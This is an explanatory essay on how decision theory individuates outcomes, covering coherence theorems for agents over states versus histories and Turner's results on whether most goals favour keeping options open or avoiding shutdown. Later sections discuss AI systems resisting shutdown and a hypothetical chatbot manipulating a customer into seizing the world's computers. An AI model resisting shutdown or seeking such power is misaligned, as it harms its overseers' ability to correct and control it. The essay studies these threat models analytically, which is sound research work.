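James Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean in "Rational Preference" (1996). He agreed that we can't allow every way of splitting outcomes, but thought we could rule some out without judging anyone's preferences. He argued that a good reason Maurice *could* have had doesn't make him rational if it wasn't his reason. So Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares that choosing the mountains means not staying at home. If Maurice doesn't care, or never noticed that his preferences form a cycle, Dreier counts him as irrational.

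The test relies on a choice Maurice can never face, between H_R and mountaineering. If H_R and H_M really are different outcomes to him, his ranking commits him to preferring H_R to mountaineering, and he can say whether he does. Transitivity therefore constrains him again, but only when his choices are taken together with his preferences about imaginary ones. No pattern of actual choices is irrational by itself. Broome had predicted this result and thought it fatal, because the Humean must then accept that rationality "does not constrain practical preferences", meaning preferences between things a person could actually choose between.

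Broome and Dreier treat the on/off machine very differently. Consider an agent that switches the machine off and then prefers pressing 0 and then 1 to pressing 0 twice, although the buttons no longer do anything. Broome requires the agent to be indifferent unless something about those buttons justifies a preference. For Dreier, it is enough that the agent really cares which buttons it presses. His account doesn't rely on claims about value, but it also can't rule out a strange preference that the agent sincerely has. Herb can also pass Dreier's test if he sincerely hates owning Fiat shares when he could have had Volkswagen.

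Mamou argues that preferring H_R to mountaineering is neither necessary nor sufficient for Maurice's pattern of choices to be rational. His character Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She picks the mountains over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over the mountains because she loves the city. But being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so she picks home over Rome. She seems as reasonable as Maurice, yet she has no reason to prefer H_R to the mountains. Another character, Alanis, is like Mauricette but does prefer H_R to the mountains. She meets the condition, but that preference doesn't explain her cycle.

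Mauricette is a problem only if we must ask everyone the question we ask Maurice. She splits the outcome of going to Rome, so we should ask her whether she prefers Rome without the homesickness to staying at home. Mamou considers a broader test of this kind and objects that people would have to check a great many imaginary comparisons before they could call themselves rational. Checking them all would be hard in a complicated choice, but that doesn't show that the test gives wrong answers.

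It may also be hard to find out what people's imaginary preferences are. Baccelli and Mongin think asking people works for simple stories like the tea invitation, but doubt it would work for the Allais choices. People may say they chose A to avoid regret, but that doesn't tell us whether they regard the zeros under B and D as different outcomes, and they may not understand that question if we ask it.

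### Letting the agent's desires fix the outcomes

On Philip Pettit's (1991) view, two outcomes are different if they differ in a property that the agent wants or wants to avoid. In Mamou's example, John wants to see a film tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, so one property of the evening attracts him and another puts him off. Maurice wants not to be a coward, so H_R and H_M are different outcomes for him. Herb's choices still form a cycle if he cares only about returns.

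Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this adds much to Dreier's account, since the properties people want are usually their reasons for preferring one outcome to another. But Dreier's account starts from preferences between outcomes, while Pettit's requires evidence of the desires behind them. Pettit concluded that decision theory depends on everyday psychology to specify what the outcomes are.

Mamou agrees that decision theory doesn't settle what the outcomes are, but he denies that this threatens the moderate Humean. He is also not convinced that everyday psychology has to settle it. Leonard Savage, who founded one of the main versions of expected utility theory, wanted a description of a decision to include everything relevant, and Mamou holds that the axioms apply only once we have such a description. Maurice is irrational if "home", "Rome" and "mountains" cover everything he cares about,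 but if they leave out his fear of being a coward, they describe the wrong problem. Only one of these can be true, so Maurice isn't free to switch between descriptions whenever it suits him.

That answers the charge that decision theory permits everything, but it leaves the hard question of which outcomes count as different to another theory, which Mamou calls for but doesn't supply. His example, a framing experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, shows why that theory matters. A disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. But when the certain option is described as "400 people will die", most prefer the gamble. Psychologists usually call this inconsistent, since 200 people survive under either description. If "saved" and "not dead" could count as different outcomes, even these preferences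 would be consistent.

### Whether to split outcomes at all

Baccelli and Mongin think that all these principles are too lenient on defenders of the axioms. Even a justified split usually saves an axiom by making it irrelevant to the apparent counterexample. They want defenders to supply a worked-out theory of the motive they appeal to, one that *implies* the choice that seemed to violate the axiom. By this standard, the regret reply to Allais fails.

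Attempts to rescue expected utility theory are more successful with a puzzle due to Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each either black or yellow, but the agent doesn't know the mix. Ellsberg's agent would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. Later theories separate uncertainty about the mix from uncertainty about the draw and apply expected utility to each. With suitable parameters, they account for the agent's choices. But they change how we describe the uncertainty rather than the outcomes, and the combined rule is no longer ordinary expected utility.

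The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, replying to Mongin and Baccelli's *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (2020), would rather keep the expected utility rule and restrict the utility function. Lara Buchak's theory, for example, lets an agent give extra weight to the worst results of a gamble, and Schwarz cites work by Richard Pettigrew that restates it in this form. The paper called this approach impractical for regret, and Schwarz concedes that this may be right. If the approach does work, its predictions come from the restrictions on the utility function. For instance, a rule that disappointment depends only on how far a payoff falls below the average would exclude some choices that expected utility alone allows.

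Filipović would stop splitting outcomes altogether. He argues that every proposed limit either permits too much or lacks a justification, and that we should stop assuming that axioms such as Transitivity apply to every decision. We could then call Herb's investments irrational for violating Transitivity without saying the same of Maurice's holidays. This keeps the axioms strong where they apply, but we still have to say where they apply, and the reasons for treating Maurice and Herb differently will probably be the same ones Broome and the Humeans disagreed about.

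## What coherence rules out when utility depends only on final states

Whether two outcomes count as the same for an agent that acts over time depends largely on whether the agent cares about states or whole histories. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo compared these two cases in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), a response to Shah's argument.

### Ngo's traveller

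Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, but the claim that advanced AI systems will look coherent concerns what they visibly do over time. To get from one to the other, we have to specify what an agent is choosing between at each step. Ngo considered two definitions:

- Definition 1: the outcomes are states of the world. An agent is coherent if we can give each state a fixed value so that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected value, counting the states it will pass through later.
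- Definition 2: the outcomes are complete histories, which Ngo calls trajectories. An agent is coherent if its choices fit some utility function over them.

Suppose an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, although it could have stayed put at any point. Under Definition 2 this can be coherent, since the agent may prefer histories that contain a round trip. Under Definition 1 it is incoherent, because no values for the three cities make the round trip the best choice. The agent would do better to stop in whichever city it values most and save the remaining fares.

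This argument depends on the fares. If travel were free, an agent that valued the cities equally could keep travelling between them forever without contradicting itself.

Yudkowsky had used the same kind of traveller as an example of incoherence, so Ngo inferred that Yudkowsky couldn't have meant Definition 2. Ngo later added a note saying he was no longer confident that the two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

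### A theorem about final states

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) studied a narrower case in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, where only the final state has value. At each time t, the agent sees the whole state and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the next state, with no randomness. The agent's policy may depend on the time and the current state, but on nothing earlier. The run ends at time T.

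If all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal. Wentworth and Lorell proved that some policies are optimal only in that trivial case. Here, an optimal policy makes a best choice from every state at every time, including states it would never reach from a particular starting point.

The proof works backwards from the end. Let V[S, t] be the value of the best final state that the agent can still reach from state S at time t. At the end, V[S, T] is just the value of S. For earlier times,

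V[S, t] = max V[S′, t+1]

where the maximum is over the states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step. A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a reachable state with the highest V.

Now take three states, A, B and C, and suppose that the agent can move from any of them to any other or stay where it is. Its policy is to move from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. The last step is enough to settle the values:

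| State at time T − 1 | Move | What optimality requires |
|---|---|---|
| A | to B | V[B, T] is at least V[A, T] and V[C, T] |
| B | to C | V[C, T] is at least V[A, T] and V[B, T] |
| C | to A | V[A, T] is at least V[B, T] and V[C, T] |

Each final state has to be at least as good as the other two, so all three have the same value. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a policy that never moves. It stays in A when it could have moved to B, and in B when it could have moved to A, so again all the states must have the same value.

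The general proof uses inconsistent choices like these. Suppose two states both lead to either X or Y at time t, and the policy picks X from one and Y from the other. If the policy is optimal, then V[X, t] = V[Y, t], so the final states it reaches from X and from Y must be equally good. If a chain of these equalities connects all the final states, the policy is optimal only if they all have equal value. If not, we can sort the final states into groups of equals. Choices between groups that run in a circle also force equality, so we merge those groups. We then rank the groups by the policy's choices between them and assign them values in that order. The policy is optimal for these values, which are not all equal.

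The theorem is weaker on the on/off machine. When T = 3, one policy turns the machine on and, at the last step, repeats whatever digit is on the screen. It picks 0 over 1 when the screen shows 0, and 1 over 0 when the screen shows 1, so it can be optimal only if the two digits have equal value. But the agent chooses between a dark screen and a lit one only once, at step 1, so it can't contradict itself about that choice. The policy is optimal if each digit has value 1 and the dark screen has value 0. Every policy on this machine is optimal for some set of values that aren't all equal.

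Even so, knowing that an agent cares only about the final screen can help us predict what it will do. Suppose such an agent prefers one digit to the other, and we see it replace a 0 with a 1 at the last step. We can then predict that it would have left a 1 alone. If its utility could depend on the whole history, we couldn't use its choice after a 0 to predict its choice after a 1.

### What happens when the restriction goes

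Suppose we can also reward the agent along the way. In the three-state example, we give it 1 for every move from A to B, B to C or C to A, and 0 for anything else. The circular policy is now optimal because it earns 1 at every step, the most any policy can earn. Wentworth and Lorell point out that we can make any policy optimal this way, by rewarding whatever it does at each step by enough to outweigh everything that could come later. Shah's construction is similar, but uses the full history instead of the current state.

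The trick works only if rewards depend on the agent's move as well as on where it ends up. If we could reward only the state the agent is in at each time, a destination would be worth the same wherever the agent came from, and the circular policy would still force all the values to be equal. An agent leaving A would have to value B at least as much as C, and an agent leaving B would have to value C at least as much as B.

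A state that records the past has the same effect as a reward for moves. A commenter on the post illustrated this with two prize rooms, A and B, each reachable from a front door or a side door. An agent that goes to A from the front and B from the side chooses inconsistently. But if "room A, entered from the front" and "room A, entered from the side" are different states, we can add a bonus of 3 for going straight ahead, and the agent's policy becomes optimal. The theorem rules something out only when different paths lead to the same state.

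Steve Byrnes, another commenter, stated this as a condition the post had left out. If every run starts in the same place and no two paths ever meet, whatever path the agent takes is the only way to reach its final state, so we can explain the path by saying the agent wanted that final state. Wentworth agreed that this was technically correct. Complete histories never meet either, which is why Shah's construction always works.

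It is unclear whether two paths ever lead to the same state in the real world. Ngo thinks that, strictly speaking, they don't. His traveller returns to San Francisco older and with new memories, so it isn't in the state it left. We normally ignore such details. If somebody refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, although the second choice leads to a state in which they remember refusing the first. But coherence doesn't require an agent to ignore such details.

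Byrnes agrees that a preference about history can in principle be restated as a preference about a final state, because the laws of physics allow us to work out the past from an exact description of the present. So a preference for never using one's little finger is equivalent to some absurdly complicated preference about air molecules in 2050. He regards this as an irrelevant technicality, because many different paths lead to endpoints that nobody could tell apart. For example, an agent that cares only about the contents of a ledger in 2050 can do as it likes for 25 years and then hack into the ledger.

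Byrnes's answer works if the agent cares about things like ledgers rather than molecules. That is an assumption about the agent's goals, much like Broome's assumption about which differences could justify Maurice's preferences.

### Optimisation at a distance

Wentworth and Lorell think that the usual triviality objection rests on a misunderstanding of coherence. They think we should ask whether a system maximises utility over some *specific* part of the world, rather than over anything at all. In their theorem, that part is the state at time T, and the theorem applies to choices the agent makes well before then. They compare coherence to the laws governing electric fields. We could produce a field of any shape by placing charges in the right positions, but the field in a region without charges has to obey strict equations. Similarly, coherence limits what an agent does at times when its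 utility doesn't directly depend on what is happening.

On this view, a utility function that fits a twitching robot is mostly about things close to the robot in space and time. If a system makes long-term plans and carries them out, its choices must fit a utility function over things far away, which is a much harder condition to satisfy. Wentworth said the theorem could allow rewards at a few earlier times, provided there were long stretches without any reward.

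One reader doubted that this argument leads to dangerous AI, because we can describe the distant effects of any system in a way that makes it seem to have aimed for them. Wentworth replied that the theorem needs only a notion of distance in space and time. That is true, but the machine with T = 3 shows that distance alone doesn't rule out such descriptions. If we count each complete record of button presses as a different final state, an agent that wants to press "off, 0, 1" also maximises utility over final states. The reader also doubted that preferences about the distant future would make a system a relentless optimiser. Byrnes suggested dropping the general claim about utility maximisers and asking whether people are likely to build systems that act on preferences about the distant future.

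The theorem involves no traders, only an agent that makes choices in different situations, so it avoids the common complaint about money pumps that nobody will offer an AI system a series of bad trades. It also extends to agents that are slightly worse than optimal. If a policy always gets within ε of the best possible value, then in the three-state example no two final values can differ by more than ε.

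Wentworth and Lorell call the theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. They say it is easy to extend it to actions with random outcomes. But if the agent can't see the whole state, the proof fails, because it no longer makes sense to assign a value to each earlier state. The agent might also move to a worse-looking state to gain information, or use part of the world to store information for later. Real agents never see the whole state. They also have limited time to think, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites an argument by Bales that behaving like an expected utility maximiser can have large downsides and few benefits.

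### Indifference

When Ngo revised his post, he added that a constant utility function makes any behaviour coherent under Definition 1 too. We could exclude agents that are indifferent too often, but he thought that choosing a threshold would make the definition subjective. One reader replied that ties are rare, because if we draw rewards at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that two courses of action tie for best is zero. But real agents don't get their goals that way, and many may not care about most of what they affect.

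Wentworth and Lorell exclude only utility functions that give every final state the same value. This excludes very little on the on/off machine. A utility function that gives the dark screen 1 and both digits 0 fits any agent that switches the machine off, however erratically the agent would have chosen digits if it had left the machine on.

A better reply is that a traveller who pays to leave a city isn't indifferent between leaving and staying, so we can find a contradiction in their choices. This works only if we already know that the agent values what it gives up.

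### Incomplete preferences

Wentworth and Lorell give every final state a value, which assumes that the agent can compare any two final states. This assumption is the Completeness axiom. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an advanced agent could violate it without ever doing worse by its own preferences.

Suppose an agent has no preference between a violin and a boat. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the violin would make it prefer the violin. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the boat would need the same utility as both the violin alone and the violin with a dollar, and the agent prefers the violin with a dollar to the violin alone.

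Such an agent can be money-pumped. It starts with the violin and a dollar, swaps them for the boat, and then swaps the boat for the violin alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, yet it ends up a dollar poorer. But the agent doesn't have to make the second swap. Thornley proposes a rule that an agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule remembers giving up the violin and a dollar, so it keeps the boat. He argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices.

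*Absolutist AI* (2023) also notes that an agent with incomplete preferences may choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards, but that nobody can show that it must. The same problem affects the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for them assume Completeness. Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that an agent must either behave like an expected utility maximiser or risk choosing such a strategy. In an exchange with Shah, he agreed that such theorems exist for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

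Wentworth once thought that incomplete preferences were harmless. He and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with such preferences has a reason to complete them. They imagine sharing a pizza. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Each can veto any swap, so Wentworth would block a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell would block one from anchovy to pepperoni.

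John and David sign a contract before anyone offers them a swap. Under it, John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni with some other probability. If they choose the right probabilities, they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which they both prefer. Once no such contract can improve matters, their joint choices fit a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell admit that the pair are oddly short-sighted when trading and far-sighted when signing the contract. They suggest that this makes more sense if a designer or a training process sets an agent's preferences in advance.

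In the comments on *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley replied that the pair need a contract only because they veto every swap that isn't an immediate improvement. An agent that looks ahead can accept anchovy to swap it for pepperoni later. An agent that doesn't look ahead won't notice what it has missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth objected that looking ahead isn't enough, because the agent would also have to know which swaps were coming. Thornley answered that it could assign probabilities to them and treat each choice as a lottery. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proved that a rule similar to Thornley's keeps an agent from choosing dominated plans even under uncertainty.

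The violin and the boat help to show what remains in dispute. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two choices the agent will face:

| | Heads: boat, or violin with a dollar | Tails: boat, or violin |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | boat | violin |
| Plan 2 | violin with a dollar | boat |

Neither choice in Plan 1 goes against a preference. But Plans 1 and 2 both give the agent a 50% chance of the boat, and Plan 2 adds a dollar to the violin, so an agent that plans before the toss will reject Plan 1. Each of the three remaining plans (Plan 2, taking the boat both times, and taking the violin both times) fits some utility function. A critic of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* complained that Petersen's rule just makes the agent complete its preferences earlier, at the first step. Petersen holds that the preferences stay incomplete, because they permit all three plans and don't determine which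 one the agent will pick.

The critic has a point about predicting behaviour, because a careful planner in this example will look like a utility maximiser. But we can't tell in advance *which* utility function it will seem to have. Thornley hopes to use this freedom to design agents that don't resist being shut down.

### Whether preferences must be over states

A reader of Ngo's post proposed a compromise between Ngo's two definitions, in which two histories count as the same outcome if no optimiser in the world would be likely to care about the difference. A random twitcher would then count as incoherent, because presumably nobody cares which random sequence it follows. Ngo replied that this argument relies on facts about which goals we expect to find in the world, and that coherence arguments add little once we have those facts.

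*Absolutist AI* describes a kind of system that would be trained to treat certain acts as forbidden, whatever the consequences. The narrower definition wouldn't apply to such a system. The paper argues that coherence arguments give it no reason to abandon its prohibitions, because those arguments assume a reward that depends only on the value of outcomes.

Ngo pointed out that no coherence theorem requires an agent to have preferences over states rather than histories. Anyone who expects advanced AI systems to care only about states needs a separate argument, and he knew of no compelling one. He thought it more plausible that even humans care about histories, because some of their goals depend on more than the state of the world at any one moment.

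## How the goal domain decides whether most goals favour keeping options

The choice between states and histories also affects the second premise of the argument about power, that most utility functions favour gaining or keeping it. Alex Turner, who led the work on the first formal theory of power-seeking, later found that nearly all utility functions over observation histories favour keeping options open, while those over action-observation histories are evenly split.

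### Counting on the on/off machine

Suppose we know an agent's goal domain but nothing else about its utility function. We give each item in the domain a value drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and every item has the same chance of getting the highest value. Since the machine involves no chance, the agent can bring about whichever item it values most. It will choose "on" if that item is available only after "on", so we just have to count the items on each side. For T = 3:

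| Goal domain | Items after "on" | Items after "off" | Share of utility functions that favour "on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final screens | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Observation histories | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Action-observation histories | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

If the agent cares only about the screen, shutting down leaves it with one possible result. If it also cares about which buttons it presses, it can still choose among four histories after shutting down. Pressing 0 and then 1 with the screen dark is as likely to be its favourite as any history with the screen lit.

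For a run of length T, the share for observation histories is

2^(T−1) / (2^(T−1) + 1)

which is 512/513, or about 99.8%, when T = 10. The other two shares stay the same however long the run lasts. There are always three final screens, and each extra step doubles the number of action-observation histories on both sides.

### Flipping pixels

The original theory used Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the whole state and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Turner had expected these assumptions to be hard to drop, but he worked out the basics of doing so in a half-hour conversation with John Wentworth. The theorems require only that the agent chooses from a finite set of lotteries and maximises expected utility. The outcomes of the lotteries can be anything, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

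We can write a lottery as a list x of probabilities, one for each outcome, a utility function as a list u of values, and the lottery's expected utility as x·u. Let C be all the lotteries the agent could bring about, and let A be those that remain available after a particular first action. The probability that this action is optimal is then

P(max of x·u over A ≥ max of x·u over C)

where u is drawn at random. On the on/off machine each lottery gives one history for certain, so this reduces to the counting above.

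Turner's main example is an agent that watches a black-and-white image for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 on its first move, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees. If it flips pixel 2, it can keep choosing which pixels to flip.

Death leads to one observation history. Surviving leaves 49 more flips, and since different flips produce different images, an image with n pixels allows n^49 observation histories. For a 100-by-100-pixel image, that is 10,000^49, or 10^196. Turner estimated that two atoms picked at random from the universe are about 10^117 times more likely to be the same atom than a utility function over observation histories is to favour death.

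The same reasoning applies when the agent loses only some of its control. Suppose flipping pixel 1 first restricts the agent to the first two pixels from then on, instead of killing it. It then has 2^49 observation histories available, compared with 10,000^49 if it flips pixel 2. The larger set has room for 5,000^49 separate copies of the smaller one, so the agent's favourite history is still almost certain to be in the larger set.

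### Permuted variants

So far we have drawn utility functions at random. Turner's theorems instead concern any utility function and its permuted variants, which assign the same values to the histories in a different order.

In a variant that favours death, the death history has a higher value than any of the N survival histories the agent could reach. If we swap its value with that of one survival history, the agent will prefer to survive. Doing this with each of the N survival histories gives us N variants that favour survival for every variant that favours death. Two different starting variants never give the same result, because we can undo any swap by exchanging death's value with that of the best survival history. So at least N/(N + 1) of the variants favour survival or are indifferent.

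On the machine with T = 3, there are 120 ways to assign five different values to the five observation histories. The dark history gets the highest value in 24 of them, and a lit history gets it in the other 96. The fraction in which a lit history comes first is again 4/5, whatever the five values are.

With action-observation histories, we can also turn every variant that favours "on" into one that favours "off". We exchange the values of "off, 0, 0" and "on, 0, 0", of "off, 0, 1" and "on, 0, 1", and so on for all four pairs. The same exchange turns every variant that favours "off" into one that favours "on", so there must be the same number of each. If all eight values are different, the 40,320 variants split into two groups of 20,160.

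The pixel-flipping agent has the same number of action sequences after every first move, even if it dies. So no first move is favoured by most utility functions over action-observation histories. Turner concluded that optimal behaviour for such functions tends to look like random twitching. This is consistent with Shah's point that, for any policy, some utility function over this domain fits it.

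### Why state-based rewards come in between

Turner also considered rewards that depend only on the state. He used an image with four pixels and assumed that the agent stays in its final state forever. If the agent maximises its average reward per step, only the final state matters.

Turner's count of the final images that a surviving agent can reach seems too high. Turner counted 16, one for each pattern of four black or white pixels, and one more image if the agent dies, which would mean that at least 16/17 (94%) of the permuted variants favour survival. But the agent flips one pixel at each step, which changes the number of white pixels by one. After 50 steps, that number is even if it started even and odd if it started odd, so the agent can reach only 8 of the 16 patterns. This lowers the guaranteed share to 8/9 (89%). Turner's count would be right if the agent could also leave the image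 unchanged for a step.

The correction doesn't affect his ranking:

| Goal domain | Tendency to favour survival |
|---|---|
| Action-observation histories | None |
| States | Moderate |
| Observation histories | Strong |

With four pixels and 50 steps, there are 4^49 observation histories (about 3 × 10^29) after the agent survives its first move, compared with 8 final images. Many histories end in the same image, and a state-based reward must assign them all the same value.

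"Moderate" describes this small image, not state-based rewards in general. With 10,000 pixels, the surviving agent can reach about 10^133 different final images, because each different set of 49 flipped pixels gives a different result. That is far fewer than 10^196, but more than enough that very few rewards favour death. On the on/off machine, by contrast, the share never rises above 2/3.

Turner suggested, based on the ranking, that a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous in AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over everything it might observe, than a random reward function would be in an optimal reinforcement learner. He also thought the results suggested that the tendency to seek power comes from having goals about observations or states of the world, so agents designed to choose approved actions rather than bring about future observations might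 avoid it.

The theorems concern only how many outcomes an agent can still reach. Turner said they don't directly prove that money or social influence would be useful for most goals, although he expected both to turn out to be ways of keeping more outcomes within reach.

### What can change the counts

In Turner's example, the result for observation histories holds only because the agent's observations don't reveal what it did after it died. Suppose each button on the on/off machine lit up when the agent pressed it, even with the screen dark. The four sequences that begin with "off" would then produce four different observation histories instead of one. Each side would have four, and the share would fall from 4/5 to 1/2.

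A world can have the same effect without any lights if its present state reveals its past, as Byrnes noted of the real world. Each sequence of actions will then generally leave the world in a different state. Turner noted that if the agent also sees the whole state, the case is the same as with action-observation histories, where no option is favoured. If the agent sees only part of the state, many different pasts can still look the same to it, and most goals can again favour keeping options open.

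Chance complicates the counting because an agent can't choose the result of a coin toss. Turner doubted that there would be any interesting tendency for action-observation histories in a random environment, but he didn't work out this case and said it would depend on the details.

In a two-step version of the on/off machine, the agent presses one of two dead buttons after "off", so there are two possible histories. After "on", it picks one of two digits and the machine tosses a fair coin to decide whether to show a dot beside it, so there are four. If we draw each history's value independently and uniformly from the range 0 to 1, "on" is best for only 49/120 of utility functions, or about 41%, rather than the 4/6 we would get by counting histories. This is because the agent can choose the digit but not the dot, so each choice after "on" gives it the average of two values, which is less likely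 to be very high than a single value.

The even split for action-observation histories also depends on letting the agent press buttons after it has been shut down. If "off" ends the run, one history follows "off" and four follow "on", so 4/5 of utility functions favour "on". Button presses after shutdown don't affect the world, and we can describe the machine with or without them. So whether most goals in this domain favour survival can depend on whether we count actions that do nothing.

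### Chess with random evaluations

A commenter on Turner's argument pointed to an old experiment in computer chess. Traditional chess programs use a procedure called minimax, which looks a certain number of moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach, and works backwards on the assumption that each player picks their best move. The commenter recalled that a program that scored positions at random still played better when it looked further ahead, apparently because it chose moves that gave its pieces more freedom.

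Beal and Smith (1994) tested chess programs that scored positions at random. A program played at random when it looked only one move ahead, but its strength rose rapidly as it looked further. A deeper search might have won just by noticing checkmates sooner. According to Levene and Fenner, in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, Beal and Smith dealt with this by letting the shallower program recognise the end of a game as far ahead as the deeper one could.

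Beal (1994), in *An Answer*, a published reply to a reader, explained that scores from a random search basically depend on the number of available moves. He expected the effect in essentially all games that people like to play, but thought Go might need an adjustment. The number of legal moves in Go falls steadily and is about the same for both players, so it is a poor indicator of who is winning. He suggested adding captured stones to the random scores, though he hadn't tried it.

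The commenter compared searches of different depths to Turner's goal domains. Looking one move ahead was like a utility function over action-observation histories, looking two moves ahead was like a state-based reward, and looking as far ahead as possible was like a utility function over observation histories. The commenter thought the program would mildly prefer moves that allow more replies when it looked two moves ahead.

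Levene and Fenner had shown that the reverse is true. The opponent chooses the reply and picks the one with the lowest score. Suppose one move allows a single reply and another allows two, and the three resulting positions get random scores. The program rejects the move with a single reply only if that reply's score is the lowest of the three, so it picks the more restrictive move two times out of three.

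When the program looks further ahead, the number of moves it will have itself also matters. Levene and Fenner say that one move *dominates* another if it never leaves the opponent with more choices later and never leaves the program with fewer. They proved that a dominating move is at least as likely to be picked as the move it dominates, and more likely if the two ever lead to different numbers of choices. The proof assumes that after a given first move, all positions at the same depth offer the same number of moves, which is only roughly true of real games.

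If neither move dominates, looking further ahead can make the program's preference alternate. Suppose one move leaves each player with one legal move on every later turn, and another leaves each with two. A program that looks two moves ahead picks the narrower option two thirds of the time. At three moves it picks the wider option 8 times out of 15, because it now makes the last choice in the search. At four it favours the narrower one again. Levene and Fenner (2023) showed in *The phenomenon of decision oscillation* that this switching between odd and even depths happens more generally when the numbers of choices stay constant within each branch.

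The chess result fits Turner's reasoning better than the commenter's comparison. In Levene and Fenner's model, each line of play gets its own random score, even if two lines lead to the same position. This is close to assigning values to action-observation histories, where Turner found no tendency to keep options open. But his result requires every first move to be followed by the same number of action sequences, and in chess a trapped player has fewer legal moves. The program favours mobility for the same reason the agent favours "on" when "off" ends the run.

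The experiment also shows that a program can keep its options open without having a lasting goal, since the program in Levene and Fenner's model gets new random scores for each search. Its play improves with search depth because mobility happens to be valuable in chess.

### An agent that can only write

Turner and one of his critics argued at length about the even split for action-observation histories. They imagined a chatbot whose text appears in the world at each step. No computer in that world runs it, so nobody can switch it off or stop it from writing.

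The critic thought such an agent could still have reason to take over. Suppose its reward is the total a customer pays over time. If some message could manipulate the customer into starting a process that seized most of the world's computers and so protected the payments from interference, an optimal agent would send that message or find something at least as good.

Turner replied that an argument about one reward function doesn't show that *most* reward functions favour taking over. If the state of the world records everything the agent has written, each sequence of messages leads to a different state, and the agent has the same number of messages to choose from whatever happens to humanity. The problem then has the same structure as filling in a row of blank boxes, one per step. Nobody would say that most ways of valuing the boxes' contents favour taking over the world, so Turner saw no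 reason to say that most of the chatbot's possible reward functions do.

The critic objected that, by Turner's reasoning, most goals would no longer favour power in any environment to which we added a log of the agent's actions, because every sequence of actions would then lead to a different state. This seemed absurd to the critic, since the log would affect nothing else.

Turner accepted that it would, if we count every possible goal over the enlarged state. But the original goals, which depend only on the world and ignore the log, still favour survival as much as before. They are now a small and unusual subset of the possible goals. It is easy to write a reward function for any sequence of actions when the environment has a log, but he thought it much harder without one. He challenged the critic to write a reward function, based only on the state of a Pac-Man game, that would make an optimal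 player begin by circling the level counterclockwise.

Turner and the critic also disagreed about whether real environments contain anything like this log. The critic suggested a security camera that films the agent's robot. Turner answered that a camera stops recording the agent's choices once the robot is destroyed, while the imaginary log keeps recording them. The critic replied that we could imagine the robot shut in a box, still moving but unable to affect anything outside. If the recording continues, the box plays the same role as the dead buttons with lights.

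In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner argued that the way an agent is built and the dynamics of its task determine the right model, so we aren't free to choose whichever model gives the answer we want. He had previously worried that a single state could really be a million states that look alike to us, in which case most reward functions would favour going there.

Even if he is right, the model doesn't determine which goals to count. The lights on the on/off machine could be real, and an agent could still have a goal that ignores them. Among goals over observation histories that ignore the lights, 4/5 favour "on", compared with half of the goals that may depend on them. Turner agreed that the goals people might want to give an AI system are highly structured, and that we should therefore still expect a tendency towards power in practice.

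### Giving more weight to simple goals

The critic wanted to weight goals by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues them, which would probably mean giving more weight to simple ones. A common way to favour simple functions is to halve a function's probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. Turner's counts don't necessarily hold under this weighting, because permuting a function can greatly change its complexity.

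Shah first thought that the result would still hold. We can turn a simple function that favours death into one that favours survival by adding a short instruction to swap two values. But the pixel example has 10^196 possible swaps, so specifying one takes about 651 bits. Each new function is then about 10^196 times less probable than the original, so all of them together are only about as probable as the original.

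The critic also pointed out that a program that makes the swap has to identify the death history, so it may need to contain a description of the whole environment. If the description takes 100 bits, the combined probability of the new functions falls by another factor of 2^100. Shah withdrew his claim, though he still expected a similar but weaker effect in practice.

This defeats Shah's proof but doesn't show that simple goals favour shutdown. On the on/off machine, "the screen is lit at the end" and "the screen is dark at the end" are about equally simple, and they favour opposite choices. To know which choice most simple goals favour, we would have to look at what they are about. For action-observation histories, Turner thought simplicity would change little, since a short program can reward almost any particular action at a particular step.

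### Turner's 2023 verdict

In May 2023 Turner wrote that his extension of the theorems was "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He warned that reading it could harm researchers' intuitions, because it treated reward functions as though they were an agent's goals.

In reinforcement learning, a reward is usually a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network, making some behaviour more likely and some less. The trained network need not value the reward, or even represent it. Real policies also aren't optimal, and Turner drops the assumption of optimality in later work. So even if most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid shutdown, it doesn't follow that training with one of them will produce a system that avoids shutdown.

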